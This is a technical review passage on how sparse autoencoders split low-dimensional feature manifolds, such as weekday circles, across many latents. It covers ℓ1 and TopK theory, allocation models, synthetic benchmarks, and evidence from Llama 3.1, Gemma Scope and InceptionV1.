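The penalty shrinks each coordinate of the reconstruction by λ. On inputs whose coordinates all exceed λ in size, the part left unreconstructed has coordinates of ±λ. Activating an additional decoder vector lowers the loss if its dot product with this remainder is larger than λ. For a unit vector with coordinates c in the basis, the dot product reaches λ‖c‖₁, where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. That sum is exactly 1 for a basis vector and larger for every other unit vector in the subspace.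 So any new direction in the subspace helps on some inputs, and it does no harm on the others because its activation can stay at zero. If the feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere and λ is below t/√d, the average saving is at least

(λ²/2) (‖c‖₁ − 1)² P,

where P is the probability that an input's coordinates all exceed λ in size and have the same signs as c wherever c is not zero.

A related theorem shows that a dictionary of fixed size is not at a local minimum of the loss if its spare latents are all copies of basis vectors, because rotating one copy slightly towards the diagonal of the basis lowers the loss.

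These results establish the sign of the effect but reveal little about its size. On the unit circle with λ = 0.1, they guarantee that adding a diagonal vector to the basis lowers the loss by at least about 0.0002, out of a total of about 0.117. The actual reduction is larger, and a calculation by hand shows how it changes as the dictionary grows.

Place N rays evenly around the circle, so that neighbouring rays are 2π/N apart. The cheapest exact reconstruction of a point uses the two rays on either side of it. If the point lies at an angle φ from the middle of the gap, the two activations add up to cos φ / cos(π/N), and averaging over the gap gives a mean cost of

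N tan(π/N) / π.

| Rays | Mean total activation for exact reconstruction | Largest error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 1.003 | 0.10 |

The penalty cannot fall below 1, because unit vectors whose activations add up to less than 1 cannot produce a vector of length 1. The excess over 1 is roughly π²/(3N²), so each doubling of the dictionary removes about three quarters of it. Going from 4 latents to 8 lowers the penalty by 0.22, while going from 16 to 32 lowers it by only 0.01. The penalty is a good reason for a circle to have eight latents instead of four, but a weak reason for it to have thirty-two.

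### Competition with rarer features

A latent that slightly reduces the loss on one feature might reduce it more on another. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, therefore treat training as a problem of allocating latents among features. Feature i appears in a fraction pᵢ of inputs and receives nᵢ latents, which leave it with a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ). The best dictionary of N latents minimises Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that the features' subspaces are perpendicular.

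Suppose a circle is present on 1% of tokens and λ is 0.1. By the ray formula, a ninth latent for the circle lowers the average loss by about 0.000012. A first latent for a missing one-dimensional feature of length 1 lowers the loss by 0.9 whenever that feature occurs. The ninth latent is therefore the better choice only if every missing feature occurs on fewer than one token in 75,000. For the thirty-third latent, the threshold is about one in 4.7 million. Features that rare may well exist, so a very large dictionary could still divide a common circle among many latents.

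Michaud and colleagues analyse the general case by assuming that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents representing it. The number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. In the second case, common manifolds take up a growing share of the latents. One manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where every other feature was one-dimensional, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

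The circle is on the safe side, since its excess loss falls as N^−2. For values spread evenly on a sphere in d dimensions, a rough scaling argument gives N^(−2/(d−1)), because halving the gaps between rays takes about 2^(d−1) times as many rays. Michaud and colleagues consider values of α up to 0.34 based on language-model scaling laws, and β would fall below 0.34 only for features of seven or more dimensions. They also suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in real dictionaries. But the slopes they measured in those dictionaries, −0.57 to −0.74, correspond to −(1+α) in their notation, which would make α negative. They leave open which case applies to real models.

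### What changes under TopK

Dalili and Mahdavi say that their ℓ1 result does not cover TopK training, which limits how many latents are active but does not penalize large activations. Three rays 120° apart can reconstruct any point on a circle exactly with two active latents. If two of the k active latents are always available for the circle, adding more rays does not improve the reconstruction.

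The incentive to split the circle returns when TopK allows few active latents. With eight rays and one active latent, the circle loses on average 5% of its squared length, and with sixteen rays 1.3%. A second active latent would recover this small loss, but activating a latent for an otherwise missing feature instead would recover all of that feature's squared length. A small budget therefore favours many directions with one active at a time. A large budget has no comparable effect, but it doesn't keep the group small either, because redundant latents incur no penalty as long as the budget has room for them. TopK can thus lead to splitting with either a small or a large budget, though no theorem shows that training produces it.

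### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe the possible outcomes within a single framework, the additive mixture of manifolds. An activation vector is a sum

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(mᵢ),

taken over the few manifolds present on that input. Here mᵢ is a point on manifold i, such as an angle on the weekday circle, and fᵢ places it in activation space. Each manifold lies in a flat subspace, possibly shifted away from the origin, and superposition arises when the dimensions of these subspaces add up to more than the model has. If every manifold is a ray, the sum reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Unlike the hypothesis of Engels and colleagues, the definition doesn't require the parts to be irreducible, and Bhalla and colleagues use it as a setting for exact statements without claiming that real networks satisfy it.

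An autoencoder captures a manifold of embedding dimension k at precision ε if one fixed set of at most k latents contributes a part of the reconstruction that is within ε of each point on the manifold. Only the activations of these latents may change from point to point. For a circle, two latents would act as a pair of coordinates.

The alternative is tiling, where different latents cover different regions of the manifold. It takes two forms. In shattering, the latents divide the manifold into patches with little overlap, so activity passes from one latent to the next along the manifold. The number of latents then depends on the manifold's size relative to the patches, not on its embedding dimension. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, the active sets overlap and change gradually along the manifold, and no group of k latents accounts for the whole manifold.

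Bhalla and colleagues tell these apart in data using the sign of the statistical coupling between each pair of latents in a group. The sign is positive if the two latents tend to be active together after accounting for the other latents. They average the signs over all pairs and compare the result with a threshold τ.

| | Size of the group | Average sign of the couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about k | at least τ |
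| Shattering | much larger than k | at most −τ |
| Dilution | much larger than k | between −τ and τ |

These categories leave some cases unclear. For example, four latents can cover a plane, one for each direction along each axis, which is about as compact as non-negative activations allow. This group would not count as capture, because opposite latents are never active together, but four is also hardly "much larger" than two.

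### When capture is possible

The subspace recovery theorem of Bhalla and colleagues gives conditions for capture. The dictionary must contain k decoder vectors that span exactly the manifold's subspace, the SAE must reconstruct the manifold with a small error, and the decoder vectors must be incoherent, meaning that no two of them have an absolute cosine similarity above some μ, with

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

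The error in the capture is then of the same order as the reconstruction error. The limit on μ is 1/3 for a circle, 1/5 for a shape in three dimensions and 1/19 for a shape in ten.

The condition comes from earlier work on greedy algorithms for sparse reconstruction. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the decoder vector with the largest absolute dot product with the input, subtracts the best fit, and repeats on the remainder. Suppose that k vectors make up the input and that the largest coefficient is 1. The vector with that coefficient has a dot product of at least 1 − (k − 1)μ with the input, because each of the others can cancel at most μ. A vector outside the set can reach at most kμ. The algorithm is sure to pick one of the right vectors if kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ, which rearranges to the limit above. Several manifolds at once need a stricter limit because they involve more vectors. For example,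 ten circles on one token involve 20 vectors and require μ below 1/39.

There is enough room for such a dictionary. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, 32,768 random directions would have a largest overlap of roughly 0.09, which is low enough for single manifolds of up to about five dimensions. Learned directions are not random, however, and can overlap much more. If sixteen directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.92, so a dictionary that has already tiled the circle fails the condition. The theorem shows that a suitable dictionary makes capture possible, but not that training would produce one, and Dalili and Mahdavi's result suggests that training with an ℓ1 penalty would not.

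The proof allows negative coefficients, but SAE activations are non-negative, which causes a further difficulty. In the toy autoencoder of Engels and colleagues, a shift in the bias let two latents cover a circle that was present on every input. If weekdays appear on one token in a hundred, the two latents must also be active on the other ninety-nine to cancel the shift. Without a shift, covering the plane takes at least three rays, and among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5. This exceeds the theorem's limit of 1/3, so an SAE that covers a centred circle this way cannot satisfy the theorem's condition.

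### The ideal decoder and the trained encoder

The proof also assumes that an "idealized sparse decoder" computes the activations, meaning a procedure such as matching pursuit that works through each input separately with the learned dictionary. A real SAE's encoder computes them in a single pass, which is much faster. But Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) note in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that it may return a worse sparse code than the dictionary allows, a difference known as the amortisation gap. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that such an encoder cannot, in general, match the best sparse inference. One step of their proof considers N inputs that each contain a single source. The correct codes form a diagonal matrix of rank N, but the encoder's values before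 the non-linearity are linear functions of M-dimensional vectors, with M smaller than N, so their matrix has rank at most M.

This gap affects the ℓ1 argument too. Dalili and Mahdavi calculate the loss with the best activations for each input, which gives a lower bound on the loss any encoder can achieve with the same dictionary. Reducing that bound doesn't guarantee a lower training loss.

On a circle, one can work out how much of the saving an encoder can reach. Suppose that the encoder has no biases, so that a feature at twice the intensity produces twice the activations, and write latent j's activation as ReLU(wⱼ · x). If the reconstruction is exact at both x and −x, subtracting one equation from the other gives

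Σⱼ (wⱼ · x) dⱼ = 2x

for every x in the plane. It follows that the dot products wⱼ · dⱼ add up to 4, and since each dⱼ has length 1, the lengths of the wⱼ add up to at least 4. Each activation averages ‖wⱼ‖/π around the circle, so the mean total is at least 4/π, or 1.27, however many latents there are. Four latents already achieve this. All the savings in the table beyond the first row are out of reach.

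Biases can help by acting as thresholds, but a threshold that works at one intensity fails at another. With sixteen rays and encoder weights that point along the decoder vectors, a latent needs a threshold of 0.92 to stay inactive when the input lies on the neighbouring ray at intensity 1. If the weights are scaled up so that an input on the latent's own ray at intensity 1 still produces an activation of 1, an input at intensity 0.9 produces no activation, and one at 1.1 produces 2.3.

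This may explain why Michaud and colleagues, in experiments on synthetic shapes, found that adding latents stopped helping at about 2d when the intensity varied, which is enough for one positive and one negative latent per axis. They consider this finding probably the strongest argument against manifolds taking over large dictionaries, and the weekday cone in GPT-2 varies in intensity.

TopK encoders don't have this problem. When only one latent can be active and the encoder weights equal the decoder vectors, TopK selects the nearest ray at every intensity and gives it the best possible activation. In a real model, though, TopK also chooses among latents for other features, so whether it selects one for a weak instance of Tuesday depends on what else the token contains.

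### Dictionaries of points

Tiling latents behave like landmarks along a manifold, so one might build the dictionary from landmarks directly. The entries in such a point-based dictionary are positions in activation space. The activations are non-negative and add up to 1, so each reconstruction is a weighted average of a few nearby points. Bhalla and colleagues show that this works well for a single manifold. If every landmark in use lies within ε of the manifold and every point of the manifold lies within ε of a landmark, then under standard conditions on density and curvature the landmarks are enough to recover the manifold's topology, such as the hole in a circle.

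The landmark method fails when manifolds occur together. If every input contains a weekday and a month, each data point is a sum such as "Tuesday plus March", so a landmark close to the data has to represent a combination. Seven days and twelve months take 84 landmarks, whereas a dictionary of directions needs at most 19 latents. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces, any landmark within ε of the joint shape is at least δ − ε away from the first manifold, where δ is the shortest length that the second one contributes. For two circles of radius 1, every such landmark is at least 1 − ε away from both. A dictionary of directions avoids this because its activations don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the weekday latents can be used alone to recover the weekday part of the sum.

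The result holds only if the second manifold contributes something to every input. Landmarks for inputs that contained only a weekday could lie on the weekday circle itself, but a language model's activation vectors usually contain many features at once. Averaging the landmarks that share a weekday would also cancel the months' contribution, provided that the months are balanced around zero, but this requires knowing which landmarks share a weekday. A split dictionary of directions presents the same kind of grouping problem.

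## Experiments on synthetic data with known shapes

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which features exist or what shapes they have. If a dictionary spreads the months over a dozen latents, either the autoencoder or the model could be the cause. With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the shapes, adds them together into artificial activation vectors, trains an ordinary autoencoder on these vectors, and compares its latents with the chosen shapes.

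### One circle on its own

In the simplest case, Engels and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with two and ten latents on points from a circle, using 20,000 steps and a sparsity weight λ of 0.1. Both latents in the smaller autoencoder were active on every point, while the ten in the larger one spread around the circle with no preferred position, so a second run could produce ten different latents for the same circle. Seven separate points, one for each weekday, would leave less freedom because a latent can point directly at one of them.

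The autoencoder uses the extra latents because they lower the loss. This table gives the loss of ideal dictionaries at λ = 0.1, calculated by hand with the best possible activations.

| Latents | Loss |
|---|---|
| 2, perpendicular, with a shifted origin | 0.17 |
| 4, one for each direction along each axis | 0.122 |
| 10, evenly spaced | 0.101 |
| Unlimited | 0.0975 |

The loss cannot reach zero, because even a latent that points exactly at the input incurs the sparsity penalty. The first four latents account for most of the possible reduction in loss.

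### Fixed and varying radius

Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on the same circle and on higher-dimensional hollow spheres of radius 1, centered on the origin. On the circle, adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens, with each latent active on a smaller arc as their number grew. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

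When the distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped falling at about 2d latents, which for a circle means four rather than dozens. The same plateau appeared with JumpReLU, a variant in which a latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold and then takes the input's full value. This fits the encoder argument, since a threshold that confines a latent to one region at one distance from the origin fails to do so at another.

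Real features probably vary in intensity, as the weekday cone in GPT-2 does, so the second set of results looks more relevant. However, the experiments compare only no variation with a fourfold range, so they don't show how much variation it takes to stop the tiling. They also omit TopK, whose encoder can pick the nearest latent at any intensity.

Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK autoencoders on single shapes. They placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space, added 5% noise, and used dictionaries of 256 latents with four active per input. The latents specialised in local regions, and the same happened with ReLU and with BatchTopK, which shares its budget of active latents across a batch of inputs. Too small a budget cannot be the reason, because these shapes need only two or three dimensions. TopK has no penalty that would either reward or discourage using the extra latents.

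### When a manifold can take over the dictionary

When a sparse autoencoder uses latents to tile a frequently occurring circle, it has fewer left for rare features. In the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, the i-th most common feature has a frequency pᵢ proportional to i^−(1+α), and representing it with nᵢ latents gives a loss of nᵢ^−β.

If every feature were one-dimensional, the solution would be simple. One latent per feature is enough, so N latents go to the N most common features. With manifolds, a further latent always helps a little. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so the gain from one more latent, pᵢ β nᵢ^−(1+β), must be the same for all features. It follows that

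nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If β is smaller than α, γ is greater than 1 and the sum of i^−γ over all features is finite. Each common manifold then keeps a fixed share of the latents as the dictionary grows. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the most common manifold takes up about a third of all latents, and doubling the dictionary multiplies the number of features found by only 1.6. If β is larger than α, the shares of the common manifolds shrink towards zero, and doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features found.

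In the simulation with only one manifold, that manifold took up about 97 million of the 100 million latents. By the same equal-gain rule, this is close to the worst case for that set-up, which occurs when β is about 0.05. The manifold takes up fewer latents when β is larger, because there is less left to gain from adding more, or when β is smaller, because each further latent gains too little.

Michaud and colleagues also measured slopes of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8, between 100 and 10,000 latents. Their description suggests that they fitted the total loss, which includes the 0.0975 that no latent can remove. If so, 0.05 is too low a value for β, because only the removable loss affects the allocation of latents. For example, if the total loss fell from 0.18 to 0.143 over that range, its slope would be 0.05, but the slope of the removable part would be 0.13. A β of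 0.05 would make the spheres almost as harmful as possible. The corrected β would make them less harmful, but it could still be below α, so they remain a possible problem.

The model also relies on two assumptions about training, one of which is that each latent serves a single feature. Engels and colleagues observed this when they trained 64 latents on two circles in perpendicular planes. Every latent that remained in use lay almost exactly in one plane or the other, although no input contained both circles.

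The other assumption is that training finds the best allocation, but experiments on data without manifolds give evidence against it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on one-dimensional features, some of which occurred only together with others. For two such features, the exact optimum is known to merge them. None of the 200 runs merged features or recovered the full dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with about ten times as many active latents as there were true features. The best match between a true feature and a learned direction typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, far below the 0.95 that Plascencia required for recovery. Knowing which dictionary minimises the loss may therefore be of little help in predicting which dictionary training produces.

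This also means that an experiment on manifolds needs a one-dimensional control. If an autoencoder cannot recover single directions, its failure on a circle may be unrelated to the circle's shape.

### Features of one to sixteen dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi included such a control in their sweep of feature dimension. They created 256 features with dimensions from 1 to 16 in a 768-dimensional space and added four of them together for each input. All features were equally frequent and had the same average squared length. They added noise with 1% of the signal's average squared length. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents on about 12 million of these inputs, with either 64 or 32 latents active per input.

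To count the latents that represent a feature, they took the inputs that contained it and projected each latent's contribution onto the feature's subspace. They summed the squared lengths of these projections for each latent, then counted how many latents made up 90% of the total. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Feature dimension | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per feature, budget 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
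| Latents per feature, budget 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| Variance explained, budget 64 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| Variance explained, budget 32 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |

The control worked, since one-dimensional features got two latents each, presumably one for positive and one for negative values. In every column except the last, the count is close to 2d under both budgets, as expected if each axis gets one latent per direction. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss levelled off at the same number when the radius varied. These features were therefore spread over several latents, but not over an ever-growing number.

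The exception is the 16-dimensional features under the budget of 32 active latents. With two latents per axis, a feature of dimension d needs about d active latents. If the dimensions are evenly mixed, four features need about 33 on average, so a budget of 32 is slightly too small for a typical input. A budget of 64 is enough even for four 16-dimensional features. The shortage fell on the largest features and hardly affected those with 12 dimensions, likely because all features are scaled equally. Each axis of a 16-dimensional feature then carries only a sixteenth of its squared length, so leaving out those axes adds the least error.

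The 647 latents did not form a fine, accurate tiling either, because more than half of the variance was missing. The whole dictionary had only 4,096 latents, so each 16-dimensional feature cannot have had 647 to itself unless there were fewer than seven such features. Many latents must have contributed to several features. This failure differs from the one in the covering theorem, where the number of latents grows because the reconstruction has to stay accurate.

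### Forty-eight shapes at once

Bhalla and colleagues used more varied shapes, namely circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, 48 in all, and placed each in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of one point from each of four randomly selected shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on 2 million inputs, using nine values of k between 3 and 25, and tested them on another million.

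The embedding dimensions of the benchmark's 48 shapes add up to 126, just under the 128 available, so by Bhalla and colleagues' definition the shapes are not in superposition, although their subspaces overlap. Bhalla and colleagues also centred every shape and scaled it to the same average size. The six circles differ only in radius, so they become identical after scaling, and the same goes for the spheres, disks and segments. That leaves at most 28 distinct shapes.

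Their main measure, the restricted R², tests how well a few latents can reconstruct one shape:

1. Run the test inputs through the autoencoder and keep those that contain the shape. The experimenter knows the shape's true contribution m to each of these inputs.
2. Find the decoder vector that explains the most variance in these contributions, subtract its share, and repeat on the remainder until there are n latents.
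3. Set all other activations to zero and decode what is left, which gives an estimate m̂ for each input.
4. Compute R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖², where m̄ is the average contribution.

Step 2 selects latents by their directions, but step 3 uses the autoencoder's actual activations. This difference matters when latents tile a shape. Suppose eight evenly spaced latents cover a circle and only the nearest one is active at each point. Step 2 can stop after selecting two perpendicular latents, because they span the plane. But those two are active on only a quarter of the circle, so the restricted R² is about 0.24.

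Bhalla and colleagues take a value near 1, with n equal to the shape's embedding dimension, to mean that the dictionary has captured the shape. A circle centred on the origin cannot reach that value, because their autoencoders have no bias and the activations that TopK keeps are in practice positive, so two latents can explain at most 75% of the variance. A dictionary with four latents, one for each direction along each axis, would score only 0.5 at n = 2. Allowing more latents might not help, because the first two already cover the whole plane and nothing in step 2 favours choosing their opposites. The measure would thus give a low score to the compact solution with 2d latents that the other two experiments point to, so it is more useful for comparing budgets than as an absolute test.

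In that comparison, the restricted R² was highest at a budget of about k = 4 and lower at smaller and larger budgets. Bhalla and colleagues described this change with two more measures. The support size is the number of latents active on at least 10% of a shape's points. The receptive field spread is the average distance between the points that activate a latent, divided by the average distance between points on the whole shape. They use these measures to distinguish shattering at low k, capture at intermediate k and dilution at high k.

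The evidence for dilution is the clearest of the three, but some of it follows from arithmetic. The shapes have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so four of them take up about 10.5 dimensions. TopK keeps k latents regardless of how many the input requires, so at k = 25 it keeps more than twice as many latents as there are dimensions.

The case for shattering is weaker, because k = 3 was the only value tested below 4. With three active latents and four shapes, the autoencoder has to omit a shape or use one latent for several. Bhalla and colleagues do describe the latents at low k as broadly shared between shapes, whereas Goodfire's summary of the same experiment describes a unique latent for every point. A clean tiling could also go undetected by the support size, because if the 512 latents divided the 48 shapes evenly, each would cover about 9% of its shape, just below the 10% needed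 to count.

The peak in capture at k = 4 is also surprising. That budget allows one active latent per shape, but capturing a circle takes at least two, and capturing all four shapes would take 10 or 11 on average. The statistical couplings between latents separated the shapes most cleanly at budgets of about 8 to 16, closer to the 10 or 11 needed. The peak may mean only that each active latent tends to belong to a single shape when k = 4.

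### How planted data differ from real activations

Bhalla and colleagues select the four shapes in each input at random, so knowing that one is present barely helps predict the others. In real text, weekdays, months and years often appear together, and an autoencoder can use fewer active latents by learning a direction for a common combination. The shapes in the benchmark are also equally common, each appearing in one input out of twelve. None of the experiments trained an autoencoder on common manifolds and much rarer features together, which is the case the allocation model is about. The simulation of that case calculated the best allocation without training an autoencoder.

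The noise is also unrealistically low, especially in the benchmark, where it has about three billionths of the signal's power. Bhalla and colleagues kept it low so that the results would reflect how the autoencoder organises shapes, not how well it removes noise. They equalised the shapes' sizes because large shapes such as Swiss rolls would otherwise have dominated the dictionary, and the autoencoder would have treated small circles as noise. Real features aren't guaranteed to be equal in size, so a small circle in a language model could be missing from the dictionary instead of being split.

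Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, criticise synthetic experiments on autoencoders in general as too small and unrealistic. Their benchmark adds correlations and hierarchies between features on a much larger scale, and reproduces several problems known from autoencoders trained on language models. One of their findings is relevant to the subspace recovery theorem, which assumes a decoder that works like matching pursuit. Autoencoders with a matching-pursuit encoder improved their reconstruction by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features. However, the benchmark assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so it tests whether autoencoders can find single directions under harder conditions and does not test how they treat circles.

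Results for one type of autoencoder may not carry over to another either. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type makes its own assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, so switching types can reveal some concepts and hide others. The plateau at 2d with a varying radius comes from experiments with ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, while the sweep over budgets used only TopK.

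## What split features look like in trained language and vision models

In a trained model, the shapes of the features are not known in advance, so a family of related latents has at least two possible explanations. The latents may cover different parts of one manifold, as they did in the synthetic experiments, or the model may represent many narrow, separate concepts, and a larger dictionary may find more of them. A single latent, such as one for Tuesday, looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires examining how the whole family responds as the input changes and what happens to the family in another dictionary.

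### Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues looked for tiling in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained 25 dictionaries, each with either 32,768 or 65,536 latents, on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 19. The dictionaries came from five types of autoencoder: ReLU with an ℓ1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together. Their main results use only the 16 dictionaries that explain more than 85% of the variance.

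For each of nine concepts, they collected inputs that differ in that concept and recorded the activation vector at the last token.

| Concept | Inputs | Shape of the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 420 | Circle |
| Year | 199 | Helix |
| Colour | About 900 | Paraboloid |
| Temperature | 150 | Line |
| Age | 99 | Line |
| Formality | 1,000 | Line |
| Sentence length | 5,000 | Line |
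| Political bias | Varies | One-dimensional |
| Geography | About 4,000 | Hierarchical tree |

Bhalla and colleagues then selected latents one at a time and measured the restricted R², the share of a concept's variance that the selected latents reconstruct. Averaged over concepts and dictionaries, this measure kept rising well after the number of latents passed the concept's embedding dimension, then levelled off. They conclude that the dictionaries dilute these concepts across a larger, partly redundant set of latents.

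The curves are good evidence against the most compact solution, in which a circle gets exactly two latents. They are weaker evidence for dilution, because even the economical solutions in the synthetic experiments used about two latents per dimension. The synthetic benchmark also had a known target, the contribution of one shape, but there is no such target for Llama. The score there presumably measures how well the selected latents reconstruct everything that differs between the inputs. This hardly matters for age, where the prompts differ only in a number, but it matters a lot for sentence length. The 5,000 Wikipedia sentences differ in nearly every other respect too, so reconstructing them would take many latents even if a single latent represented length.

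### Latents for years and days

The responses of individual latents are more informative. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of the top ten latents in each dictionary against the input year. The activations rose and fell smoothly, and neighbouring latents overlapped. In most dictionaries, some latents carried information about the decade, while others were active on years with the same last digit.

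This pattern fits a helix. If the helix makes one turn per decade, a decade latent covers a stretch of its length and a last-digit latent covers one side of it. Tokenization is a simpler explanation. Llama's tokenizer splits a year such as 1987 into "198" and "7", and the recorded vector belongs to the "7". A latent for "7" would be active every ten years, and a latent for the preceding token, "198", would mark the decade, whether or not the model arranges years on a helix. But discrete labels for the two tokens would not explain smooth responses, such as a latent for 7 that is also weakly active on 6 and 8. Bhalla and colleagues describe the responses as smooth but do not report their width.

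For weekdays, they sampled points throughout the space of the first three principal components, ran each point through an autoencoder, and coloured it by its most active latent. The latents were selective for individual days. TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle, while ℓ1 autoencoders divided it along flat boundaries. Since every point gets one colour, the method would produce separate regions even if several latents were active everywhere. Seven unrelated day concepts would also produce seven regions, so this result does little to separate the two explanations.

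### Curve detectors in a vision model

An earlier example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Some of its neurons are curve detectors, which respond to curves within a limited range of orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five of the network's early layers and tested the curve latents on synthetic images of curves with different orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations that no known neuron covered.

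Orientation is a better test than weekdays because a researcher can draw a curve at any angle, including angles between the preferred angles of two latents. The latents' responses were graded, and together they covered the range of orientations more fully than the neurons had. Gorton does not interpret this as a manifold, describes the paper as a very early report, and does not compare dictionaries of different sizes.

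The model's own neurons already respond to different orientations, so the split among the latents may come from the model rather than the autoencoder. If each neuron responds only to a narrow range of orientations, the activation vectors for all orientations form a closed curve that bends through many dimensions. Two latents could not reconstruct such a curve, and a larger set would be a reasonable description of it.

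Another of Gorton's results fits the argument that sparsity favours local latents. A neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations was split among three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. As Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the maximum activation of the latent for both orientations fell, and the maximum activations of the other two rose.

### How closely latents crowd together

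If a dictionary uses very many latents on a low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring decoder vectors must point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues checked for this by measuring each decoder vector's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour. They first tested autoencoders trained on layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B, taken from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders. The similarities were well above those of random vectors, but few were extremely high.

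Some of these dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In one dictionary with about 262,000 latents, Michaud and colleagues found that each of those neighbours was dead, meaning that it never activated across more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not dividing a manifold. Many of the latents still in use responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the autoencoder started to tile a manifold during training and then lost one latent of each pair when the two came too close.

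A similarity threshold of 0.97 detects only very fine tiling. Neighbouring latents evenly spaced on a flat circle reach it when there are at least 26 of them, or 19 if the decoder vectors also share a component as long as the circle's radius. On a flat circle, neighbours would have a similarity of 0.87 with twelve month latents and 0.62 with seven weekday latents. The Gemma Scope result is therefore evidence that these dictionaries do not put large numbers of latents on low-dimensional shapes, but it does not show whether they split features into seven or twelve pieces.

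In InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of 7,680 latents did have a very similar neighbour. These latents came from the layer that contains the curve detectors, so fine tiling is plausible. However, the ℓ1 penalty does little to discourage two copies of the same latent, and Michaud and colleagues warn that the pairs may be duplicates. Comparing the inputs that activate each latent in a pair would help distinguish duplicates from neighbouring tiles, because only duplicates should respond to the same inputs.

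### Splitting into narrower concepts

Much of the splitting in real dictionaries does not involve a continuous variable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one Gemma Scope latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". No intermediate values exist between lowercase and uppercase, so a manifold would not help explain this split.

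They also identified a less visible kind of splitting, which they call absorption. It occurs when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the model represents these two features as perpendicular directions of length 1. Reconstructing "short" with a separate latent for each takes a total activation of 2, while a single latent pointing along their sum takes only √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "short" latent that includes the first-letter direction and a "starts with S" latent that stays inactive on that word.

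Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four one-dimensional features. The autoencoder recovered all four exactly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another.

The same thing happened with "short" in a Gemma Scope dictionary. A latent that responded to most tokens starting with S was inactive on "short", while a latent for the word itself was active. The word latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the S latent's, but the word latent was active about five times as strongly. Setting the word latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the letter direction from the latent's contribution, the effect was no longer significant. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they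 tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

Absorption can reproduce part of a manifold's geometry. Suppose that seven day latents have each absorbed a general "weekday" direction equal in length to their own day-specific direction. Every pair then has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the latents form a cluster even though there is no circle. But the cluster has no order, since Monday is as close to Thursday as to Tuesday. Absorption alone therefore doesn't explain the calendar order that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral 7B and GPT-2.

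Larger dictionaries also add concepts that smaller ones lack. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. A latent carried new information if adding it improved the reconstruction. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented much the same thing, so the latent had to replace its counterparts. Testing every combination would have taken too much compute, so they counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every decoder vector in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. They doubled the dictionary size four times, from 768 latents to 12,288. On average, adding the new latents and swapping the others both improved the reconstruction.

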